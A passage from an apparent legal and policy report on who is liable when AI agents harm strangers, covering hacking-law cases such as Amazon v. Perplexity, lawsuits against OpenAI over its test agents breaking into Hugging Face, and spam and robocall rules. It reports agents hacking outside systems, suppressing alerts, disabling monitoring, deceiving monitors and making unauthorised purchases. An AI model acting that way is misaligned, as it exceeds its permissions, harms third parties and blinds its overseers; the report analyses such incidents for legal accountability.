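An operator who knowingly sends an agent into a system it has no right to enter therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent did more harm there than expected. The Morris ruling is much less useful against an operator who never meant the agent to go in. Unlike Morris, Andrew Bird, whose agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waitlist, did not choose the method of entry or write the code that used it.

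### How much interference makes a trespass

Trespass to chattels is an old tort that covers interfering with someone's movable property without taking it away. A host can use it against a program even if the program hasn't bypassed a password or other barrier.

Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people compare auctions across many sites. To collect the listings, its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. The two companies discussed a licence but couldn't agree on terms, and eBay blocked 169 internet addresses that it connected with the software. Bidder's Edge got round the block with proxy servers, which made its requests seem to come from other addresses. By eBay's figures, the visits never exceeded 1.53% of the requests it received.

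In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), a federal judge in California considered whether Bidder's Edge had intentionally interfered with eBay's computers without authorisation and caused damage. He granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, usually when the claimant seems likely to win. There was little sign that Bidder's Edge's software had slowed eBay down. The judge was more concerned that other companies would send similar programs if he allowed this one, and that together they might overwhelm the site. He added that Bidder's Edge had deprived eBay of the capacity it used, even if the amount was small.

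The California Supreme Court took a narrower view three years later in Intel v. Hamidi. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. Intel told him to stop and tried to block his emails, but he got through by switching to other computers. He did not breach any security, and he took people off his list if they asked. Intel complained about the time its staff had spent reading and trying to block the messages.

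By four votes to three, the court held that electronic contact is not a trespass unless it damages the recipient's computers or impairs their functioning. It did not count employees' wasted time or Intel's annoyance at the content as injuries to a computer. The majority accepted the eBay decision as a case about threatened overload, but said the decision would misstate California law if it meant that any unwanted use of a machine was a trespass.

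The misconfigured price monitor that slows a company's service to a halt would meet this test. The shop running it didn't mean to cause harm, but the tort requires only an intention to make contact with the property, and the shop did intend its agent to contact those servers. The company could also argue that its loss was not purely economic, since its own equipment had stopped working properly. Wikimedia has not said that OpenAI's agents caused its outage, but if it could prove that they did, it would have a plausible claim for the same reason. Scott Shambaugh would have no claim under this tort, because the post about him harmed his reputation and not his computer.

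The eBay judge's worry about imitators is well founded now that thousands of people can cheaply send agents to the same site. But it is uncomfortable to restrain one operator because of what others might do, and after Hamidi a host will probably need evidence of a real threat to its machines.

### A user's consent against the host's refusal

Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage their accounts on several social networks in one place. In a 2008 promotion, it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends. When users agreed to take part, Power's software used their Facebook accounts to invite their friends, which caused Facebook's computers to send more than 60,000 emails. Facebook wrote to Power demanding that it stop, then blocked its IP address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

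In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power broke the CFAA and California's hacking statute. The violation began when Power kept accessing Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from Facebook. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was enough permission. The court compared Power to a man whose friend asks him to fetch jewellery from her safe deposit box. If he arrives with a shotgun and the bank bans him, the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to go back in. The court also held Power's founder, Steven Vachani, personally liable, and the trial judge later set damages at $79,640.50.

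Under this ruling, breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the same court also doubted that the Act covers pages anyone can read without logging in. The danger for an operator lies in continuing to send a program into password-protected areas after the host has individually told that operator to keep out.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the browser came out that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction under the CFAA and the California statute. Her reasoning was close to the safe deposit box analogy. Cooley's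 *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) summarises it as holding that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that permission from Amazon's customers made no difference.

The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the appeal. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested the case could be seen as one where "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", and Perplexity then goes in. Stockopedia reported that his colleague John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

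On 4 August the court lifted the injunction because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and that word refers to persons. The Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so the person accessing Amazon is the customer who uses it, through the customer's own computer. The judges also drew support from the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, because they feared that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who shop with an agent. They reached the same result under the California statute, even though it also covers a person who causes somebody else's access.

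Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, but the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and they expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. The case has gone back to the district court.

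ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court asked who was accessing Amazon, not whether Perplexity had authorisation. The court therefore did not hold that a customer's permission defeats a host's refusal. Power Ventures is still good law for a company that itself accesses the host's system.

The difference between the two cases is small. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a passage of the opinion in which the court says the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's computers therefore direct the Assistant throughout. The court read this as proof that the Assistant was not independent, but one could as easily read it as proof that Perplexity was taking part. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy,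 expects courts to examine closely what each provider does for its users, and thinks that at some undefined point the provider will become the one who acts. An agent that runs wholly on its developer's servers, and logs in from there, could well be past that point.

The opinion matters more to operators than to developers, because if the user of an agent is the one who enters, the host can pursue the user. A footnote preserves Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service for customers, so Amazon could close the accounts of people who shop with agents or sue them for breach of contract. Goldman asks whether it could also bring hacking claims against them. Given Power Ventures, breaking the terms alone shouldn't be enough for a hacking claim, and the judges plainly disliked the idea of prosecuting shoppers. A customer who ignored a personal letter of refusal would be in a weaker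 position.

### Whether an agent must announce itself

Programs that visit websites usually send a short label, called a user-agent string, that describes the software. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon complained, but the Ninth Circuit didn't have to decide whether Perplexity's refusal was wrong, because it had already found that Perplexity was not the one accessing the site.

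None of these cases establishes a duty to announce an agent, but disguise has hurt defendants. Bidder's Edge and Power both changed addresses to get past a block, which made it hard for either to claim it thought it had permission. Hamidi did much the same and still won because he had harmed no computer. Evasion therefore doesn't turn harmless contact into a trespass.

There are good arguments for and against labelling agents. A host that can't recognise agents can't apply different rules to them or find out which one is causing trouble. But a label lets a dominant shop shut out any tool that might send its customers elsewhere. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which promotes free speech, had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the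 hacking laws. A label that hosts may use to stop abuse but not to exclude competitors could meet both concerns, though no court in these cases had the power to design one.

### LASST v. OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents has led to two suits in San Francisco Superior Court. Neither has produced a reported ruling, so the claims in both are still allegations.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing that access. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

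Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under that statute, so Hugging Face could seek damages but LASST can't. LASST has instead brought its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that break some other law. A private claimant must have lost money or property through the practice. To meet this requirement, LASST cites "dozens of hours of work" that its staff diverted from other projects to explain the incident to regulators, campaigners and the public, including three briefings. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held, in a case brought by the state's medical association, that diverted staff time can be enough. The work must serve a mission the organisation already had, and preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

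Private claimants can't recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST isn't asking for any. It wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. But such an order would not have stopped the agents' attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI didn't know about it. LASST also asks the court to ban unfair business practices more generally, which might do more, depending on how precisely a judge was willing to word the ban.

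OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites CNBC's view that the lawsuit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

### Proving knowledge when nobody chose the target

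The ruling for Perplexity helps LASST with one part of its case, showing that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face. If an agent is a tool and the person using it does the accessing, then OpenAI did the accessing, because OpenAI, not a customer, was running the agents. State judges don't have to follow a federal court's reading of a California statute, but they may well find this reasoning natural.

Knowledge is much harder to prove, because the statute covers only a person who acts "knowingly" and nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face as a target. LASST alleges that the agents themselves accessed the systems knowingly, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

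LASST quotes METR's finding that some agents reasoned that their actions were "out of scope and unethical". Another described the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". If human employees had written those words, a court would normally treat their knowledge as the company's. But the law attributes people's knowledge to a company, and a tool has no knowledge to attribute. LASST can't comfortably rely on the Ninth Circuit to show that OpenAI did the accessing and then ask the judge to treat the same tool as having knowledge. A court could create a special rule, as some scholars propose for vicarious liability, but it would be making new law under a statute that also carries criminal penalties.

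The remaining question is what OpenAI's staff knew. They had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service before the tests resumed in July without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST's case as one about agents that OpenAI knew "were running amok". But knowing that agents have misbehaved is different from knowing that they are entering another company's computers. The Morris case doesn't settle whether the first kind of knowledge is enough, because Morris fully intended his worm to enter other people's machines.

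Wilful blindness might be enough to prove knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. An email showing that a manager expected the agents to break into outside systems and told staff not to look would satisfy that test. According to OpenAI's published account, however, staff investigated some alerts, fixed the problems they could see and restarted the tests too soon. On those facts, recklessness looks easier to prove than knowledge. The complaint's points about disabled safeguards and unsolvable tasks also mainly concern how much risk OpenAI took. Internal messages could change this assessment if the case gets far enough for LASST to see them.

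California's ban on the autonomy defence, which LASST cites, doesn't solve this problem either, because LASST has to prove knowledge whatever OpenAI argues. If it can't, LASST can still argue that it is unfair for OpenAI to leave outsiders to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair practices as well as unlawful ones, and this claim wouldn't depend on anyone at OpenAI having known about Hugging Face.

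Hacking law therefore works best against an operator that has been warned. Once Facebook's letter arrived, Power knew it didn't have permission. Hugging Face couldn't send such a letter during the attack because it didn't know whose agents they were. An operator that nobody can trace can't be sued, or sent the warning that would make a lawsuit winnable. The bill that Senators Hawley and Murphy have announced would ease this problem only for claims against developers.

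### California's public nuisance claim

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on behalf of California on 16 November. His suit relies on what OpenAI knew about the danger of its testing and what the company told the public.

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets, that affects a considerable number of people. The usual remedy is an order to end it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

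In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a public nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. Prosecutors had to show that the companies knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint, but not that they knew which children it would poison. If a court took the same approach to OpenAI, California would have to prove that the company knew its tests were dangerous to outsiders, but not that it knew of the attack on Hugging Face. The warnings in May and July make it easier to argue that the company knew of the danger.

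Other courts have resisted. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the company had no control over the drugs once it had sold them. OpenAI can't easily make that argument, because it was running the agents for its own purposes when they attacked, much like a factory whose fumes drift over a town. It has a better argument about scale, because the known victims are a fairly small number of organisations and Bonta's warnings about power grids and hospitals concern possible future attacks. A judge would have to decide whether the risk of such attacks itself interferes with the public's rights.

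Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading people, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law. He contrasts its promises about safety with models that, he alleges, ignore instructions, deceive the systems monitoring them and carry out cyberattacks on third parties. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This claim doesn't require proof of hacking or nuisance, and an attorney general, unlike LASST, needn't show a loss of his own. But it depends on what OpenAI said, so it wouldn't work against an operator that had made no promises to the public.

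The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits from the practices it complains of, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Stanciuc adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

According to Boone, Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the big AI developers have found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. He also said that most cases found so far had been of low severity, with little or no impact. Other laboratories do have the same problem, as far as their own disclosures show, but this is a weak answer in law. The tugboat owners in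 The T.J. Hooper lost even though few of their competitors carried radios. The point about severity is stronger, because a nuisance must be substantial.

When the California Attorney General's Office announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), it objected that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. But civil penalties go to public funds, and an injunction awards no money. Even if California and LASST both won everything they have asked for, Hugging Face might not recover any of what it spent rebuilding its systems.

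### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face has the simplest claim. It owns or leases the machines and had to replace credentials and hire investigators, so it can seek damages without relying on a theory about diverted staff time. If it sued under the hacking statute, it would face the same problem as LASST with the knowledge requirement. It could also claim negligence, or trespass, since the agents took administrative control of some of its servers.

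Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and "radical transparency", including complete traces of what the models did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). These may well be worth more to a company that hosts AI models than a judgment after years of litigation. A public request also cost almost nothing to make, though OpenAI had no obligation to grant it.

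LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group acted because "the obvious potential plaintiff" was doing nothing, for structural reasons that he didn't explain in that interview. One likely reason is that OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, and a platform that depends on AI developers has reason to be careful about suing one. A stranger harmed by a hobbyist's agent has no such relationship to protect, but also couldn't expect to get $100 million in computing power by asking for it.

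Hugging Face may still change its mind and sue. California's hacking statute lets a computer's owner sue within three years of the act or of discovering the damage, whichever is later.

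## Rules on spam, robocalls and ticket bots, and what they achieved

Email and telephone users have struggled for decades with senders and callers they can't trace, and legislators have tried to solve the problem with rules that make someone responsible for automated contact with strangers. Although nobody designed these rules as tests, researchers can study them as rough natural experiments. Each rule put a duty on particular people at a known date, and somebody often counted the messages, calls or lawsuits that followed.

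### Who answers for an email

When the US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, it estimated that unsolicited advertising made up more than half of all email, up from 7% in 2001. The Act allows such email but regulates it. The United States Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022) requires a commercial message to have true headers (the details of where it came from and how it travelled), an honest subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. Once a recipient opts out, the sender has ten business days to stop.

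These duties fall on whoever "initiates" a message, meaning the person who sends it and anyone who "procures" it by intentionally paying or inducing another person to send it on their behalf. Two people can initiate the same email, so a pill seller that hires a spammer still has duties under the Act. Under a separate rule, a business that lets others promote it through emails with false headers breaks the law if it knew or should have known about the emails, expected to profit from them, and took no reasonable action to prevent them or to detect and report them.

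Under the Act, an operator whose AI agent emails strangers to sell them something probably initiates those emails directly, since the agent is not another person whom the operator could pay or induce to send them. But the Act is mainly about advertising and would not cover an agent that attacks someone on a blog.

People who receive spam can't sue under the CAN-SPAM Act, which leaves enforcement to federal agencies, the states and internet access providers. A state can claim up to $250 per message, but the court may reduce the award if the defendant had taken commercially reasonable precautions. An internet provider that sues someone who paid for spam must also show that the defendant knew the spammer was habitually breaking the law or consciously avoided finding out.

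### Whether the Act reduced spam

Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, analysed about 2.07 million emails sent between 1998 and 2008 to bait addresses, which exist only to attract spam. He found that the Act had no observable effect on the amount of spam, or on how much of it came from the United States. Compliance with two of the Act's rules didn't change, and compliance with a third fell. His software looked for words such as "unsubscribe", so it couldn't tell whether an opt-out worked. Kigerl cites an earlier study of 1,100 messages, in which 14.3% complied six months after the Act took effect and 5.7% did two years after.

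Other measures conflicted. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the Act, counted the spam it received each day and concluded that the volume had levelled off. MessageLabs, a security company, measured spam as a share of all email and found that it rose from 60% to 80% in about a year. In December 2005 the FTC told Congress that spam had begun to fall, but acknowledged that better filters might have contributed more to the decline than the law had (Mark, 2005, in *FTC*).

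Comparing spam volumes before and after 2004 can't show whether the Act worked, because nobody knows how much spam people would have sent without it. A flat count could mean that the Act did nothing or that it prevented a rise. Unrelated events can also hide a law's effect or be mistaken for it. In November 2008, two internet companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers controlled large networks of infected computers. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight, then climbed back over the following months.

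Kigerl (2015), in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, used 5.5 million messages to compare each month's spam with the enforcement reported in the news, a better method than comparing two periods. More trials and convictions, and more total days in detention, were associated with less spam the following month. Fines had no detectable effect, perhaps because successful spammers could afford them. News reports of spammers being detained were associated with more spam, and he suggests this is because short detentions made the punishment look trivial.

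Enforcement rose and fell many times, so a single coincidence, such as the McColo shutdown, is less likely to explain the whole pattern. But the results are correlations, and the explanation for the effect of news reports is a guess. Kigerl says cases were rare because the FTC was short of money and internet providers had little financial reason to sue, since recipients bore most of the cost of spam.

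### A registry without authentication

Congress had asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry, modelled on the Do Not Call list that had opened in 2003 and quickly become popular. In June 2004 the FTC advised against it. The agency thought a registry would not reduce spam, couldn't be enforced effectively and might make the problem worse, since spammers could use it to find working addresses.

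The do-not-call list worked because most telemarketers were businesses that investigators could find. Email senders, however, could falsify where a message came from. Meng Weng Wong, who founded a group working on email authentication, told eWeek that a registry without accountability would be like a "do not break into my house list". The FTC therefore made authentication of a message's origin a prerequisite for any do-not-email registry.

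Authentication did spread, but largely because email providers wanted it. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail, and Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to its users. This shows that providers can change how people send mail, but not that spam fell, because spammers can authenticate their addresses too.

### Banks as the weak point

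In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for someone in the spam business who would be harder to replace than the spammer. They collected almost a billion links from three months of spam and traced the websites selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. They also placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the money.

Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses, but it was a weaker target because a spammer could buy a new address for less than a dollar. Getting a new bank was much harder, because few banks would knowingly accept such risky customers, and those that did made checks that took days or longer. Levchenko and colleagues had shown that pressure on the banks ought to work, but hardly anyone had tried it yet.

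Brand owners soon began buying goods from the sites, identifying the accounts that took payment and complaining to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales networks over two years and compared accounts that closed after a complaint with accounts that closed without one. Among software sellers, the researchers could no longer buy anything from the network after 6 of the 16 closures that followed a complaint (38%), compared with 8 of the 44 that did not (18%). One participant in a Russian-language forum announced that all the counterfeit software networks had closed.

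Pharmacies coped better with complaints. They usually moved to a new bank after one, and 13% stopped selling, compared with 18% of those that drew no complaint. Some began phoning customers or requiring photo ID to keep out test buyers, and a marketer for one network reported that only about a tenth of his orders were now going through.

These numbers are small, and they measure sellers' ability to take payment, not the amount of spam in people's inboxes. The software campaign was also unusually thorough because a large manufacturer was losing sales and had good reason to pursue every new account. Nobody with a similar incentive acted for the people who merely had to delete the emails.

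### When a seller answers for its telemarketers

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts automated and prerecorded calls and lets recipients sue for $500 or more per unlawful call. DISH Network, a satellite television company, sold many of its subscriptions through independent retailers, some of which called people who had asked not to be called. DISH said the retailers were responsible.

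In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled that a seller doesn't itself "initiate" a call that a telemarketer makes, but can be vicariously liable for it in three situations. The first is authority, where the telemarketer is the seller's legal agent. The second is apparent authority, where the seller's behaviour gives consumers reason to think that the telemarketer acts for it, for example by letting the telemarketer use the seller's name and enter orders in the seller's computers. The third is ratification, where the seller learns of the unlawful calls and keeps the business they bring in.

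The FCC reasoned that consumers often can't identify the telemarketer, which may be abroad or have no money, while the seller is well placed to choose and supervise it. In 2014 a federal appeals court treated the FCC's examples as nonbinding guidance. But the underlying rules come from ordinary agency law, and courts have continued to apply them.

The federal government and four states sued DISH in 2009. In 2017, in United States v. DISH Network, a judge in Illinois ordered the company to pay $280 million over tens of millions of calls by DISH and its retailers. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling on liability in 2020, accepting that the retailers were DISH's legal agents even though their contracts called them independent contractors. But it told the judge to base the amount on the harm done, not on DISH's wealth. The parties settled for $210 million. In a separate case over one retailer's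 calls, consumers won $61 million.

These sums gave every large company a reason to watch its telemarketers. There is no comparable measurement of how many calls that prevented, and the rule has no effect on fraudsters who aren't working for a legitimate seller.

### Signed calls and a database of phone companies

Congress next put duties on the companies that carry calls. In a 2019 law, it directed the FCC to require them to authenticate caller ID by the end of June 2021, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature, and the company that delivers the call checks it. The first company also grades the call. An A means it knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network.

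Five years after the deadline, many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls to hundreds of phone companies using the company's software arrived signed, the highest share it has recorded. The technology company TNS (2026) found that 85% of calls between the largest American carriers were signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of those between smaller ones. Many small carriers still use older equipment that can't pass the signature on.

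Robocalls can also carry A-grade signatures. In the TransNexus data, 1.6% of A-grade calls were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-grade calls, so an A does indicate that a call is less likely to be a robocall. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71% of those calls. A robocaller can rent a real number from a phone company that asks few questions, and the signature is then accurate. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) tightened its rules for internet phone companies because robocallers had been using their access to numbers to get around authentication and tracing.

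The Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in April 2021, is meant to deal with such companies. Each phone company must file its identity and its plan for preventing illegal calls, and may accept calls directly only from other companies listed in the database. Removal cuts a company off from the American network. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain themselves. The FCC (2025) removed 185 of them on 6 August 2025 and more than 1,200 on 25 August. The FCC (2026) removed another 14 in September 2026 and gave other companies two days to start blocking calls from those 14.

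More than 11,000 filings remain in the database, and many may be worth little. The FCC's proposed rules, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), describe plans with hardly any content and files in formats that the agency's software can't search. The FCC suspects that some companies chose those formats on purpose. Companies that it removes can also find ways back in. The FCC now considers its requirement to take "reasonable steps" too lax and proposes to require "affirmative, effective measures" instead, along with more information about who owns and runs each company.

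Americans still get a lot of robocalls. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports between 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, using estimates from YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a recent dip to 48.7 billion over the previous 12 months, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022.

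Robocalls fell after the mass removals of 2025, but the timing is weak evidence that the removals caused the fall. YouMail's total includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, and some fraudsters may have switched to text messages. Complaints to the FCC have also fallen, according to In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*, but people who get robocalls every day may have stopped complaining.

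### Ticket bots

Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in 2016 because resellers were using software to buy concert tickets faster than any person could. The Act forbids getting around a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. It also forbids reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the evasion, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it.

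The FTC brought no case for four years. In January 2021 it settled with three New York resellers, which it accused of buying more than 150,000 tickets through hundreds of accounts in false or borrowed names. The companies agreed to $31 million in penalties but paid $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the full amount. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland reseller that it accused of buying almost 380,000 tickets in about a year. The next month it sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging among other things that Ticketmaster knowingly let resellers exceed its ticket limits.

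Nobody seems to have measured whether the Act reduced the use of ticket bots. Live Nation's president told senators in 2023 that a sale of Taylor Swift tickets had drawn three times as much bot traffic as the company had ever seen, though he had an obvious interest in blaming bots for the sale's collapse. Resellers had little reason to fear the Act because so few cases were brought under it, so its record is better evidence of how it was enforced than of whether the rule itself works.

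The Act could apply to an ordinary fan who uses an AI agent. If the fan asks for eight tickets when the limit is four, the agent might open a second account under another name. The ban on evading limits has no explicit intent requirement. If a court regards the agent as the fan's tool, as the Ninth Circuit regarded Perplexity's shopping assistant, the fan may be the one who broke the law.

### Bots that pretend to be people

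Since July 2019, California has made it illegal to pass a bot off as human to someone in the state, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law places the duty on the person who uses the bot and none on the platform.

The law is severely limited. It defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated, so an operator who writes some of the posts may fall outside it. It defines an online platform as a public site with at least 10 million American visitors a month, and it requires proof that the operator intended to deceive. It has led to no well-known judgment, and there is no good measurement of whether more bots now identify themselves.

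California's law would not have helped Scott Shambaugh. The post about him wasn't selling anything or seeking votes, and a bot can comply with the law without revealing who runs it.

### What carries over to AI agents

CAN-SPAM's rule for advertised businesses and the DISH ruling both put duties on whoever benefits, but the CAN-SPAM rule would be easier to adapt to AI agents. The DISH ruling depends on there being a telemarketer that can itself break the law, so it would help mainly where an operator hired another company to run the agents. The CAN-SPAM rule covers a business that stood to gain, should have known what was happening and took no reasonable action, whether or not anyone was its legal agent.

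A legislature could apply that test to operators, but it would have to decide what counts as a gain. MJ Rathbun's operator was apparently not trying to make money. A law that counted only financial benefit would not cover such hobbyists, however careless they were.

The record on phone calls supports the FTC's view that authentication should come before a registry, but it also shows how easily both can become mere formalities. The phone company that vouches for a robocaller usually earns money from the calls. Agent identifiers could fail in the same way if operators can buy them from a company that barely checks its customers' identities and loses nothing when it gets them wrong. A registry of agents would need a way to penalise companies that vouch for bad operators and to stop those companies from returning under new names.

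Of the measures in this record, pressure on intermediaries had the best results, at least against counterfeit software, but it worked because the sellers needed banks to get paid. Many operators sell nothing through their agents. For them, the nearest equivalent to the banks is the companies that host AI models. These companies could suspend an operator's account, but MJ Rathbun's operator used several of them, and anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloaded model without a hosting company. Cutting people off also harms innocent customers. When the FCC removes a phone company, its honest customers lose their service along with the robocallers.

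### Operators who mean no harm

Spammers and ticket resellers act deliberately, the first to send spam and the second to get around ticket limits. A real risk of prison may deter someone deciding whether to send ten million emails, but it will do much less to deter an operator who thinks the agent is fixing bugs, because that operator isn't considering a crime. For such operators, the more useful part of CAN-SPAM is probably the lower damages for defendants who took reasonable precautions, which reward them for setting limits on their agents before anything goes wrong.

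Some duties should also be easier to enforce on well-meaning operators. Kigerl's bait addresses attracted spammers, so his results are weak evidence about ordinary companies, many of which put a working unsubscribe link in every email. An operator with nothing to hide might accept an identifier and a contact address just as readily if the software supplied them by default. The spam figures may therefore understate how well such duties would work for most operators, though they are a better guide to people like MJ Rathbun's operator, who stayed anonymous even while apologising.

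## Economic models of who should pay

Operators have to decide how much to spend on preventing accidental harm. Economists have modelled this kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly for drivers and factories. For each liability rule, their models show who bears the loss and predict what someone who weighs costs in dollars will do. The models can't determine what that person deserves to pay.

### How much care, and how much activity

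Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the standard model. A person who might injure a stranger spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If the injurer must pay h after every accident, that sum is also the injurer's own expected cost, so even a selfish injurer picks the best level. An operator under this rule takes a precaution when it costs less than the expected liability it avoids.

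Suppose an agent is worth $120 a month to its operator. Without supervision, it has a 2% chance each month of doing $10,000 of harm to a stranger, so the expected harm is $200. Supervision costs $100 a month, mostly in the operator's time, and cuts the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $50. Because supervision prevents $150 of expected harm for $100, running the agent with it is better than running the agent without it.

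Not running the agent at all would be better still. With supervision it costs $150 a month, including the remaining harm to strangers, and it is worth only $120. An agent worth $160 would justify its cost. Economists call this second decision, about whether and how often to do a risky thing, the level of activity. It is separate from the decision about how carefully to do it.

Strict liability leads the operator to make both decisions correctly if victims can always find the operator. The operator expects to pay $200 a month without supervision and $150 with it, so it switches the agent off. Negligence leads it to make only the first decision correctly. If a court treats supervision as reasonable care, an operator who supervises pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The operator spends $100 a month on supervision, keeps the agent running and gains $20, while strangers bear $50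 of expected harm. Shavell thinks courts leave activity levels out of negligence because they would struggle to determine the right level. A judge can much more easily find out whether someone supervised an agent than whether its errands were worth doing.

The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate an agent's risk to third parties. In the model, the answer depends on how much risk remains. If supervision cut the chance of harm to 0.01%, third parties would bear losses of about a dollar a month, and the defect in negligence would hardly matter. But safeguards for agents can fail. Haykel describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard against unauthorised purchases.

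### When victims may not find the operator

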